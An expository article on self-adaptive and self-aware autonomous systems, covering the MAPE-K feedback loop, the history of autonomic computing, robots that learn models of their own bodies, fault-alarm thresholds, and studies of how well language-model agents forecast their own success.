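# Autonomous systems that model themselves, reorganise and learn in operation, and how their behaviour can be assured

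## What it means for a system to adapt, organise and know itself

A self-adaptive system is a machine or program that changes its own behaviour or structure while it runs, in response to conditions its designers could not determine in advance. Robots, data centres and software assistants built on language models can all be self-adaptive. Some also keep a record of their own condition, regroup with other machines, or continue learning after delivery. Engineers study these abilities under several overlapping names, but the abilities are easier to tell apart in a single machine.

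In this invented example, a six-rotor drone is photographing the underside of a road bridge from two metres away to find cracks, and three other drones share the job. Halfway along, a bearing wears and one motor produces only 70 per cent of the thrust that the flight controller commands.

The drone's software may register the loss by comparing commanded with measured motor speed and storing an estimate for that rotor. This gives the drone knowledge of its own condition but does not by itself change how the drone flies. The software may also switch to another behaviour, such as flying more slowly and further from the concrete. The team may rearrange itself, with neighbouring drones exchanging messages and taking over the remaining spans. Engineers call this self-organisation if no central controller directs the exchange. Finally, the software may learn. After several such flights, it changes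 how it estimates thrust from vibration, so the same sensor reading leads to a different response.

Any of these can happen without the others. An ordinary flight controller raises power to the weak rotor as soon as the drone tilts, and it may keep the drone level without any record that a motor is failing. A team of drones can divide up the work of a member that has stopped communicating, even if none of them has diagnosed the fault.

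### One turn of the loop

Engineers divide a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the task, and the managing system observes the managed system and alters it. The division depends on what each part acts on, not on whether it is hardware or software. In the drone, the flight controller belongs to the managed system, along with the rotors and the camera, because it acts on the motors and, through them, on the drone's position. The managing system acts on the flight controller, for instance by lowering its speed limit. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the managed system as dealing with users' concerns about the domain, and the managing system as dealing with concerns about those concerns.

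The context is the set of conditions, inside and outside the system, that affect which behaviour is right. In this example, they are the wind, the distance to the bridge, the battery charge and the weak motor. An adaptation option is a configuration or behaviour that the system could switch to.

The managing system usually works in a feedback cycle called MAPE-K, in which it monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using knowledge that all four steps share. Kephart and Chess (2003) gave the cycle its standard form in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. For the drone, one cycle could go as follows.

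- **Monitor.** The software collects motor speeds, currents, position and wind estimates. It writes to the shared knowledge that rotor four delivers 70 per cent of its commanded thrust.
- **Analyse.** It checks whether the drone still meets its goals and, if not, evaluates the options. Suppose the drone must stay at least one metre from the bridge, must land with a fifth of its charge left, and should photograph as many spans as it can. Carrying on unchanged fails, because a gust could now push the drone to within 80 centimetres of the concrete. Flying at half speed from four metres keeps the distance and leaves enough charge for two of the three remaining spans. Going home at once is safe and yields no photographs.
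- **Plan.** The software takes the half-speed option and works out an order of steps. The drone backs away from the bridge before anything in the flight controller changes, since changing settings close to the concrete is a risk of its own. A new route follows, and then a message that offers the third span to a neighbour.
- **Execute.** The software sends the commands and records what it has changed.

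In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) separates critical properties, which the system must never violate, from best-effort properties, for which it seeks a good balance between performance and resources. In this example, the distance and the battery reserve are critical, and the number of photographs is best-effort. Without that ranking, the analysis could allow a metre less clearance in order to photograph another span.

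The cycle then repeats, and the next pass shows whether the forecast was accurate. If the drone uses more power at half speed than the software predicted, it may have to skip the second span as well. The loop's timing also matters, because one that reacts within milliseconds may reconfigure the drone for a single gust, and one that waits a minute may act too late.

### Where the ideas came from

The field is slightly older than its best-known document. *Introduction*, by Robertson, Laddaga and Shrobe, presented the papers from the first international workshop on self-adaptive software, held in Oxford in April 2000. The aim was software that copes better with unpredictable and sometimes hostile surroundings.

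The following year Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, raised the matter with the whole computing industry in IBM's *autonomic computing* (2001). He expected there to be too few skilled administrators to keep complex computing systems running. Some operating environments already had more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers. Horn took his model from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort, and listed eight characteristics that a comparable computing system would need. The first was that it must "know itself", by which he meant have detailed knowledge of its components, their current status, their ultimate capacity and their connections to other systems. He also asked how often such a system should take control actions, how much delay it could accept between an action and its effect, and how both would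 affect its stability.

Kephart and Chess, also at IBM, turned the programme into an architecture. Its basic unit, the autonomic element, consists of one or more managed elements and an autonomic manager, which correspond to the managed and managing systems above. They grouped the manager's work under configuration, optimisation, healing and protection, and illustrated healing with an accounting system that upgrades itself. The system installs five new software modules, but minutes later automatic tests find faulty output from three of them and it returns to its old version. A diagnostic component then uses information about module dependencies to work out that one of the three caused all the faults, and sends a report to a human developer. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control in stages, with automated functions at first only gathering information, later suggesting actions,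 and eventually making the lower-level decisions.

Organic computing, a research programme that developed mainly in Germany, applied similar aims to large collections of devices that organise themselves. Its engineers wanted to keep the benefits of decentralisation while adding a layer that would observe the whole system and intervene when its collective behaviour went wrong.

Work on self-awareness as a distinct subject began around 2004, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a workshop on it in Washington. Researchers in robotics, processor design, networking and cloud services then adopted the term independently. A 2011 survey by Peter Lewis and others found that these groups seldom read one another's work and that their assumptions often conflicted, though they seemed to share the hypothesis that a self-aware system can better manage trade-offs between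 its goals at run time.

### Self-awareness in the engineering sense

In *Self-aware Computing Systems*, Lewis starts from the psychologist Alain Morin's definition of self-awareness as "the capacity to become the object of one's own attention". Computational self-awareness is the engineering counterpart, meaning a system's usable knowledge of its own state, history, goals, abilities and effects. The drone's estimate for rotor four counts as usable because the analysis step draws on it to compare options, but it would not count if it were only stored in a log file that no component ever read.

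Conventions differ on how much self-knowledge a system needs to count as self-aware. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri's *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* reserves "explicit self-awareness" for a system with a full self-model, meaning a representation of itself that its general reasoning can use and communicate. The report distinguishes this from self-monitoring, such as a device checking its battery, and from self-explanation, the ability to recount and justify what it did. Lewis prefers a scale, adapted from the psychologist Ulric Neisser, that runs from awareness of stimuli, through awareness of interactions and of time, to awareness of one's own thoughts. He adds that a collective can be self-aware even if no single component represents the whole. The damaged drone qualifies at a modest level on Lewis's scale but probably does not meet the workshop's criterion.

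Amir and colleagues also gave an example of problems caused by a lack of self-knowledge. KRAKEN, a program from the company Cycorp, asked people questions to fill a knowledge base. Early versions did not represent their own goals or their reasons for asking, so they could not judge whether a question was worth asking or recognise that their questions might be annoying the user. Cycorp responded by having the program keep a formal record of the whole exchange, which it could then reason about. Adaptivity does not require such self-knowledge, and the workshop report acknowledges that a system may be robust without any explicit self-awareness.

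None of this implies that the machine feels anything. Morin's definition concerns the self as an object, the "me" that one can inspect, while psychologists also speak of the self as the subject of experience, the "I". Philosophers draw a related distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* reports Owen Flanagan's version, which separates a low-level sense of experiences as one's own from the more demanding activity of thinking about one's own narrative self. Lewis borrows the vocabulary of the "I" when he writes of a system's experiences, but he uses it to distinguish knowledge of internal phenomena from knowledge of external ones. A table of six thrust estimates, read by a planning routine, fully meets the engineering definition, but it is not evidence for or against the drone having subjective experience.

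### Fixed rules, frozen models and learning in operation

Systems that respond to their surroundings differ in how much of the response their designers decided in advance. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, switching the heater on at one temperature and off at another. Sifakis classes it as automated but not autonomous, because it has an explicit controller with fixed goals and its input signals need no interpretation. The drone could work the same way, with a rule to land whenever any rotor falls below 80 per cent.

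A trained model replaces the hand-written rule with one that a computer has fitted to data. Suppose engineers train a neural network on thousands of simulated faults, so that it estimates lost thrust from vibration and current, and then install it with its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) locked. Write *x* for the sensor readings, *θ* for the parameters and *a* for the response. The frozen model computes

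*a* = *f*(*x*; *θ*)

with the same *θ* on every flight. The response varies because the readings vary, but the mapping from readings to responses stays put. Nobody may be able to state that mapping in words, yet engineers can test it in the workshop and expect the same mapping at the bridge.

Learning in operation removes that constancy. After each flight, or during it, an update rule *U* uses the new data *d* to change the parameters:

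*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*θ*ₜ, *d*ₜ)

A system that learns in operation can respond differently to the same readings in March and in June. Horn predicted that systems would at first heal themselves using rules written by human experts, and would later begin to discover new rules on their own.

When the drone records in its stored state that rotor four is weak, its later behaviour also changes, even though its parameters stay the same. However, a fixed procedure still turns the record into action, and engineers can test that procedure with any record they like. Such testing works well when the record is six thrust estimates, but much less well when it is free text.

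### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next fragment of a text is. To write, it picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Its parameters are set by training on very large collections of writing. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and used 570 gigabytes of processed text, according to Li and colleagues. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on narrower data so that it follows instructions or handles a specialised task. In most products the parameters don't change after that. A user can still steer the model by placing examples in its input. This is called in-context learning, a somewhat misleading name because the examples don't change the parameters and influence the output only while they remain in the input.

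A language model by itself only produces text. A language-model agent combines the model with tools, memory and control code so that it can carry out tasks. If the task is to repair a failing web service, the control code gives the model a description of the fault, a list of permitted commands and some notes from earlier repairs. The model generates a command, and the control code runs it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the service recovers or the agent reaches a set limit. The scaffold is everything in the agent except the model: the prompts (the standing instructions and other text given to the model), the memory, the tools and the control code.

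Such an agent can be part of a managing system. Li and colleagues describe early studies in which language models did the analysing and planning in the MAPE-K loop, and others in which the models adjusted the configuration of faulty distributed software.

An agent can also change while its model stays the same. Suppose it saves a note that it should always restart the database before checking the network. The note is included in the input for the next repair, where it works as a new rule that no developer wrote or tested. A lasting change like this, made by an agent to its own scaffold or model, is called self-revision. Because of self-revision, the fact that many deployed agents have frozen models gives little assurance that their behaviour will stay the same.

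### Why freedom to change makes prediction harder

The case for adaptation is that a fixed design is reliable only in the conditions its designers had in mind. A drone that never changes its behaviour is easy to predict, but it may hit a bridge if it has a weak rotor in a gusty wind. The ability to change its behaviour lets a system cope with unforeseen faults, but also makes its later behaviour harder to predict.

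Part of the difficulty is the number of configurations to test. If each drone can choose among five speed limits, four distances and three routes, it has 60 configurations, and a team of four has 60⁴, or almost 13 million. Simulating each for one minute, one after another, would take about 25 years, even with the weather held constant. Still, that set is finite, and engineers can shrink it by ruling combinations out. Learning in operation makes testing harder still, because it can produce behaviours that did not exist when the tests took place.

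Behaviour can also keep shifting when several machines learn in a group, even if nothing outside the group changes, because each machine is adapting to the others. Kephart and Chess warned in 2003 that theory offered no guarantee that such a group would settle, and that researchers had already observed instabilities. They also wrote that self-management would greatly reduce human errors in running a system but magnify the consequences of any error in the goals people set. If someone had entered the drone's minimum clearance as ten centimetres, the loop described above would have worked as designed and flown the drone that close to get more photographs.

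All this affects assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will meet its requirements. Most such evidence comes from tests of the system as delivered. Kephart and Chess doubted that anyone could build a test system as large and complex as the real one, and suggested testing new elements in place, alongside older, trusted ones that do similar work. This is a sensible way to check a replacement part, but it is less useful for a behaviour the system has only just learned, because there may be no trusted counterpart to run beside it.

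## How a machine builds and updates a model of itself

A self-model lets a system predict the results of its own actions. The bridge drone's six thrust estimates become part of a self-model when the software combines them with equations for how thrust moves the airframe. The software can then predict how far a gust would push the drone with rotor four at 70 per cent.

A fuller self-model would also include the drone's structure (six rotors on arms of a known length), its current state (battery charge, motor temperatures), its abilities (top speed, camera range) and its limits (the steepest tilt from which it can recover). It may also include the drone's goals, so that the software can check a predicted result against them. Engineers can write all this by hand, or the machine can learn parts of it from its own movements. In both cases the software predicts the sensor readings that will follow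 an action, compares them with the actual readings, and revises the model if the two keep differing. A language model's knowledge of its own abilities is harder to check in this way, because engineers have no separate table or simulation to inspect.

### Private and public knowledge, and five levels

Some of a machine's knowledge about itself comes from inside it and some from its surroundings. Lewis, Chandra and colleagues took this distinction from psychology in *A Survey of Self-Awareness and Its Application in Computing Systems*. They require a self-aware node, their term for one unit in a larger system, to have both kinds of knowledge. Private knowledge is about the node's internal state. Public knowledge is enough information about its environment to work out how other parts of the system perceive it. The drone's estimate of its battery charge is private. If it also tracks whether the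 other three drones still list it as available for work, that knowledge is public.

In *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems* (2015), Lewis, Chandra and colleagues divided the scale based on Neisser's work into five levels. The drone examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the system can find out | Example in the drone | Private or public |
|---|---|---|---|
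| Stimulus awareness | What is acting on it now | A gust is tilting the airframe | Either |
| Interaction awareness | Which reactions its own actions cause | Neighbours usually accept a span when it offers one | Usually public |
| Time awareness | What has happened and what probably will | Rotor four has lost five points of thrust in ten flights | Either |
| Goal awareness | Its current goals, preferences and constraints | One metre of clearance outranks another photograph | Either |
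| Meta-self-awareness | Its own levels of awareness and how it uses them | Its wear forecasts are poor in cold weather | Private |

A system may need only one or two of these levels. Meta-self-awareness lets it compare a level's benefits with the resources it uses, so the drone could switch to a simpler wear forecast on cold days or stop forecasting. Lewis and colleagues also require a system to be able to update its knowledge. A drone with a fixed factory table of rotor strengths has information about itself, but by their definition the table is only a product of its programmer's expertise. The levels don't measure accuracy, so a drone that forecasts wear has time awareness even if its forecasts are usually wrong.

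### Architecture models at runtime

Designers can write down a program's structure exactly in an architecture model, which lists the program's components, the connections between them and their current arrangement. They normally draw this model before they build the system. In a self-adaptive system, the managing system keeps a copy of the model, updates it while the program runs, and tries out changes on it before changing the program.

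Suppose a web server can handle 100 requests a second and 80 arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, the average response time is 1/(100 − 80), or 0.05 seconds. If arrivals rise to 95 a second, it becomes 1/(100 − 95), or 0.2 seconds. The managing system can use the same formula to predict the effect of adding a second server. With 47.5 requests a second going to each, the predicted time is 1/(100 − 47.5), or about 0.02 seconds. If the measured time after the change is 0.1 seconds, something is missing from the model. Perhaps both servers wait for the same database.

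*A Reference Architecture and Modelling Principles for Architectural Stability based on Self-Awareness* (Salama, Bahsoon and Buyya, 2018) links a model of this sort to a second one that represents the system's goals. The goal model records how far earlier adaptations satisfied each goal, and the software consults that record when it chooses the next adaptation. The software predicts the effect of each possible change using queueing theory and Markov models, which describe a system as moving between states with given probabilities. Salama and colleagues tested the design on a simulated cloud service, with the number of requests following the traffic pattern of the 1998 football World Cup, and found that it kept the quality of service more stable. A real data centre would be a harder test, because it also has faults and delays that the simulation left out.

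### The four-legged robot of 2006

A robot's body is harder to model than a program, because no sensor directly measures how the parts fit together. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, demonstrated a robot that could work this out by moving. It had four legs, eight motorised joints with a sensor on each, and two sensors for the tilt of its body. The software had data on the commands it sent and how the body tilted afterwards, but it had no drawing of the robot. The robot went through the following cycle.

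1. The robot makes a random movement and records the resulting tilt.
2. A search program produces 15 candidate body models that try to explain the record so far. Each is a small simulation of a body whose parts form some arrangement of chains and branches.
3. The program tries out possible movements on all the candidates and picks the one on which their predictions disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the candidates to fit the longer record.

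The third step reduces the number of movements the robot needs to make. If two candidates both predict that lifting a certain leg will tilt the robot ten degrees to the left, lifting it will not help to decide between them. But when they predict opposite tilts for another movement, trying it once gives strong evidence against one of them. After 16 movements, the program took the most accurate candidate and searched in simulation for a sequence of joint angles that would move the robot forward.

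The researchers compared this method with two others that used random movements, allowing each method 16 movements and roughly 250,000 internal simulations. The random methods found the correct arrangement of body parts in 7 and 8 of 30 runs, while choosing movements by disagreement found it in 13 of 30. Disagreement among the final candidates also gave a rough indication of how far to trust the result, since runs with more disagreement tended to have larger errors (a correlation of 0.425).

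For the walking tests, the researchers used the model from the run with the closest agreement. The program generated 30 gaits from this model, and unlike 30 random gaits, they consistently moved the real robot forward. The distances travelled differed somewhat from the predictions, probably because of friction and because the robot could tip either way from a symmetrical posture. Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured* compares the movement to an inchworm throwing its body forward.

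The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program started from the good model and kept its arrangement of parts, so it only had to work out which limbs had changed length. After 16 more movements, its estimate of the damaged leg's length was off by 2.17 centimetres on average, compared with 5.60 and 4.55 for the random methods. The true length was 9.7 centimetres, so even the best method was off by more than a fifth. The model was still good enough to generate a new, hobbling gait that kept the robot moving forward. Scientific American reports that the researchers had set the time between movements to 20 minutes, so 16 movements would have taken about five hours.

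### Body models learned from cameras

The 2006 robot had to choose among simulations built from parts that its designers had specified. Later systems train a neural network to represent the body. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained one for a robot arm that computes

*s* = *F*(*C*(*x*), *K*(*a*))

Here *x* is a point in space and *a* is a set of joint angles. The networks *C* and *K* process *x* and *a* respectively, and *F* combines the results into *s*, the distance from the point to the robot's surface. To touch an object, the software searches for joint angles that make *s* zero at points on the object. To avoid an obstacle, it rejects joint angles that bring the robot's surface too close to it.

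Five depth cameras recorded the real arm in 7,888 random poses, at about eight seconds each, or about 17 and a half hours in total. The finished model was accurate to about one per cent of the workspace. In a simulated test with 100 obstacle problems, a planner using the model returned 95 paths it classed as collision-free, of which 92 actually avoided collisions.

Chen and colleagues then unplugged one of the real arm's motors, leaving its joint stuck at 90 degrees, and in a separate test attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. Both changes produced a large gap between the predicted and observed shapes. To find the cause, the software searched for the joint angles that best fit the camera images. With the motor unplugged, the inferred angle of its joint stayed near 90 degrees whatever the command, which pointed to that motor. With the stick attached, all the inferred angles matched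 the commands, so the arm's shape must have changed. After fifty new observations and about eight minutes of further training, the model matched the arm again.

Lipson's group later built a self-model using one ordinary camera. For *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), they recorded 12,000 small images of a four-jointed arm in different poses. For any point in space, their network estimates whether the arm occupies it and whether the camera could see it there. Multiplying these two values and adding up the products along each line of sight gives a predicted silhouette. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and real silhouettes, so it needs no three-dimensional measurements. With the trained model, the arm could follow a spiral and steer around obstacles whose positions were already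 known. When the researchers fitted a bent link, the predictions stopped matching the images, and further training on images of the bent arm reduced the error again. The researchers had built the way the first two joints rotate into the network's design, so the network did not learn this from the images.

A walking robot can't rely on a camera that stands beside it, so Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, put the camera on a four-legged robot with 12 motors. From five successive images and a proposed command, their network predicted the robot's change of position and orientation as six numbers. The robot compared 100 possible commands at a time and chose the one with the best predicted result. The researchers then replaced one leg with a shortened copy, and the robot veered to the right. A second network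 estimated the actual motion from the images, which showed that it no longer matched the predictions. The robot moved randomly for about 30 minutes to collect 7,000 steps of data, and after retraining it could walk forward again.

MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes another group's use of this approach, in a soft robotic hand that has no sensors and relies on a single camera filming its movements. But these models depend on the quality of the images they learn from. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) repeated the single-camera arm experiment with the original data and code, then added blur and two kinds of image noise, which made the predictions of the arm's shape and movement much worse. On a similar arm that they built, the original method also failed against a cluttered, colourful background, because it separates the robot from its surroundings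 by colour. Cleaning up the images and using a better method of picking out the robot restored performance to near its original level.

A model can also reproduce the images well and still be wrong about the joints. Hu, Lin and Lipson acknowledged that they could measure their model's accuracy only on two-dimensional images. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) addressed this problem by using images to learn the robot's appearance and a few measured hand positions to locate each joint's axis. Their model predicted the position of the end of a real six-jointed arm with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 millimetres for a calibrated version of the standard model.

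### When a prediction error counts as a fault

The arm and the walking robot both treated a large gap between prediction and observation as a sign of damage. A robot in regular use needs a number for "large", because its predictions are never exact, even when nothing is broken. Engineers can get one by measuring the error many times on a healthy machine and calculating its mean *μ* and its standard deviation *σ*, which expresses how widely the errors usually spread. If *y* is a new reading and *ŷ* the prediction, the software raises an alarm when

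|*y* − *ŷ* − *μ*| > *kσ*

The engineers choose *k*. A small value catches faults quickly but also reacts to ordinary noise.

Suppose the drone checks the thrust of a rotor ten times a second, and that with a healthy rotor the error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, 0.27 per cent of healthy readings fall more than three standard deviations from the mean. At 36,000 readings an hour, that produces about 97 false alarms an hour. If the rotor suddenly loses six points of thrust, the errors centre on the alarm line for *k* = 3, so about half of them cross it, and the alarm comes after two readings on average. The table shows the results for other rules.

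| Alarm rule | False alarms per hour | Average delay for a six-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3*σ* | 97 | 0.2 seconds |
| One reading beyond 4*σ* | 2.3 | 0.6 seconds |
| One reading beyond 5*σ* | 0.02 | 4.4 seconds |
| Average of 25 readings beyond five of its own standard deviations | At most 0.02 | About 0.8 seconds |

Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel out. The average of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.4 points (2 divided by the square root of 25), so the alarm line can move down from ten points to two. Smaller faults still take longer. A loss of one point would reach the alarm line only if the software averaged about 100 readings, which takes ten seconds of flight. The original failure, in which the rotor lost 30 points, would trigger any of these rules almost at once.

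In practice, a gust affects many readings in a row, so their errors aren't independent and averaging removes less of the noise than the calculation suggests. The software also can't tell from the error alone whether the machine or its surroundings have changed. A weak motor and a steady side wind may both push the drone off course, and the software needs more evidence, such as the current each motor draws, to tell them apart.

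### Adapting in under a minute

Detecting damage takes seconds, but the walking robot needed half an hour of new data to recover. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) shortened the recovery by doing most of the learning before any damage occurred. Their robot is a soft wrist with six actuators, each a plastic lattice rolled into a cylinder that lengthens or shortens when a motor twists it. A camera inside the wrist measures how the lattices deform, and the self-model uses this to estimate the forces and torques on the wrist. Cutting or melting a lattice changes its stiffness, which makes the estimates wrong.

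A lattice has a countable number of links, so the researchers could list 54 places where it might suffer a cut or a burn. They collected about six hours of measurements from intact and damaged actuators and trained two networks on them. One compresses any combination of cuts and burns into three numbers. The other predicts force and torque from those numbers and the actuator's pose. The researchers then picked 30 widely differing damage states, *z*₁ to *z*₃₀. After real damage, the software estimates the force as a weighted sum of the predictions for these 30 states:

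*y*(*P*) = *a*₁*W*(*P*, *z*₁) + … + *a*₃₀*W*(*P*, *z*₃₀)

*P* is the pose and *W* is the second network. Neither network changes at this stage. The software only has to find the weights *a*₁ to *a*₃₀ that best fit new measurements, which is a standard calculation.

For a single actuator this took 37 seconds, including 30 to collect data, and reduced the squared error by 87 per cent on average. Avtges and colleagues also mounted the wrist on a robot arm that had to slide along a curved surface using only the wrist's sense of force. The undamaged wrist kept contact for 85 per cent of the path. After the researchers burned one actuator and cut another, the arm lost contact before the end of the path, but with new weights it again kept contact for 85 per cent, averaged over three trials. Other robots recover by searching for a movement that works, without diagnosing the damage, but that method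 would not give the arm an estimate of force.

The speed depends on damaging and measuring many actuators beforehand, and fitting the weights requires a trustworthy reference, such as a separate force sensor or an object of known weight. The wrist in these experiments also only had to sense correctly, whereas the 2006 robot had to find a new way of walking.

### Whether more self-knowledge gives better adaptation

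These experiments show that a robot with a suitable, up-to-date model of itself adapts better than one with a wrong model. They don't show that adding more self-knowledge keeps improving the result. The cloud computing study by Lewis and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They compared their own design, which had stimulus, interaction, time and goal awareness, with a well-known three-layer architecture, and judged that their design coped better with changing goals and workloads. However, the comparison was qualitative, and they noted that their design might need more communication between its parts.

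Gathering self-knowledge can harm the machine. The robot with the broken leg had to keep moving for half an hour to learn about its new condition, and Avtges and colleagues point out that a partly broken machine may deteriorate further while it adapts. The benefit of a more detailed self-model also depends on the task. An arm that works among obstacles needs to model its whole shape, but the legged robot managed with a model that predicted six numbers.

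A self-model can also become misleading if it isn't updated when the body changes. In the wrist experiments, accuracy dropped most when the researchers used weights from the undamaged wrist on a partly damaged one. Constant updating could prevent this, but it can also hide slow wear. If the drone refits its model after every flight and a rotor loses half a point of thrust each time, no single flight produces a large error, yet after 40 flights the rotor has lost 20 points. To detect this, the software would also have to keep the original model and compare the rotor with it.

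The robot controller in *Know Your Body* (2026) keeps numbered versions of its body model and separates permanent parts from temporary ones. When the robot changes its grip on a tool, the controller discards the tool's recorded position but keeps its model of the fingers. Correcting the model can also change what past experience shows. If the robot missed a cup because its model had the wrong length for the tool, it still missed, but the miss is no longer evidence that the planned movement was bad.

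A robot's self-model cannot represent some faults. After the damage, the 2006 robot could change only the limb lengths in its model, so it might have mistaken a loose joint for a shorter leg. Chen and colleagues assumed in their diagnosis that either a motor had broken or the robot's shape had changed, and left the case of both at once to future work. More detail of the same kind would not remove such limits. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), for example, a humanoid learned a three-dimensional model of its body and used it to copy a person's movements, but it needed an external support to stay upright because the model covered the body's geometry and none of its physics.

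## What language models know about themselves

Since a language model has no separate self-model to inspect, researchers usually ask it questions about itself and compare the answers with something they can measure. Some questions concern its abilities, such as whether it can complete a task. Others concern its dispositions and internal states, such as whether it favours risky choices or which concept is active in its calculations. A model may also have information about its situation, such as whether it is working for a real user or being tested. Good results in one of these areas are weak evidence about the others, and each area needs its own kind of experiment.

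### Forecasting success

Suppose an agent that repairs web services must decide whether to attempt a repair or call a person. A successful repair gains 1 and a failed one costs 3. If *p* is the probability of success, the average result of an attempt is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that forecasts 90 per cent will therefore go ahead, with an expected gain of 0.6. If such repairs actually succeed 60 per cent of the time, it loses 0.6 per attempt on average because its forecast was wrong, even though its decision rule was sound.

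A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that 90 per cent of the tasks it rates at 90 per cent succeed. To calculate the expected calibration error, which measures how far forecasts are from this, researchers group them by probability, take the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps. A simpler measure, overconfidence, is the average forecast minus the overall success rate.

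Calibration alone would not make the agent useful. An agent that forecast 60 per cent for every repair would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but it would decline them all. Suppose that half the repairs are easy and succeed 90 per cent of the time, and the other half 30 per cent. Attempting only the easy half would gain 0.6 per attempt. To do that, the agent must give higher forecasts to the repairs it is more likely to complete, an ability researchers call discrimination. They often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

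Early results were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, a model could partly distinguish the arithmetic and programming problems it could solve from those it couldn't, but its probabilities on these subjects were poorly calibrated.

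Kadavath and colleagues also pointed out that a model that forecasts failure on a hard question may have learned which questions are hard in general, and nothing about itself. This ambiguity affects later work. When the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data, the models predicted their own results somewhat better than each other's, so at least some of the knowledge was specific to the model.

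### Agents that expect to succeed

An agent's task may take dozens of steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first tested models on 1,140 short programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

The researchers then offered each model nine jobs in a row, chosen so that it had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do each one. The model earned a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and saw the outcome of every job it accepted. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models still forecast success rates above 50 per cent, even after failing half the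 jobs they had accepted. Their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those forecasts, so the poor results came mainly from the forecasts, as in the repair example.

Seeing its finished work may not help a language model judge whether that work succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote a fix, and another copy examined it and estimated the probability that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73 per cent, but only 35 per cent of the fixes worked. For all three models in the study, forecasts made before the work started were slightly better at separating successes from failures than those made afterwards (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex), though with 100 tasks the difference may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that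 a plausible-looking fix distracts from the difficulty of the task.

Telling the reviewing copy to search for bugs reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. But its forecasts fell by about the same amount for good and bad fixes, so the instruction made it more pessimistic without making it better at spotting failures. A standard statistical correction of the original forecasts reduced the error to 0.01. An engineer with a record of past forecasts and results can therefore recalibrate an agent's forecasts, at least while the tasks and the agent stay the same, but this cannot improve the agent's ability to tell successes from failures.

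Newer models have since replaced the three in that study. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gives figures from October 2026 for three models with publicly available parameters. The models had to predict their success at command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2 is among the strongest models with public parameters, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. The table shows their results on the easier of two task sets. The two studies used different tasks, so their rows are not directly comparable.

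| Model | Time of forecast | Actual success | Overconfidence | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | After the work | 22% | 55 points | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After the work | 35% | 38 points | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After the work | 27% | 34 points | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before the work | 42% | 38 points | Suvarna and colleagues |
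| Tmax-9B | Before the work | 55% | 22 points | Suvarna and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Before the work | 73% | 13 points | Suvarna and colleagues |

On the harder set, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 15 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 41. A forecast may depend little on which model makes it. On one task in that set, which involved authentication on a web connection, both models forecast 88 per cent success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

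GLM-5.2's forecasts were better but contained little usable information. Suvarna and colleagues calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier tasks. Forecasting 73 per cent for every task would have scored about 0.20 (0.73 × 0.27).

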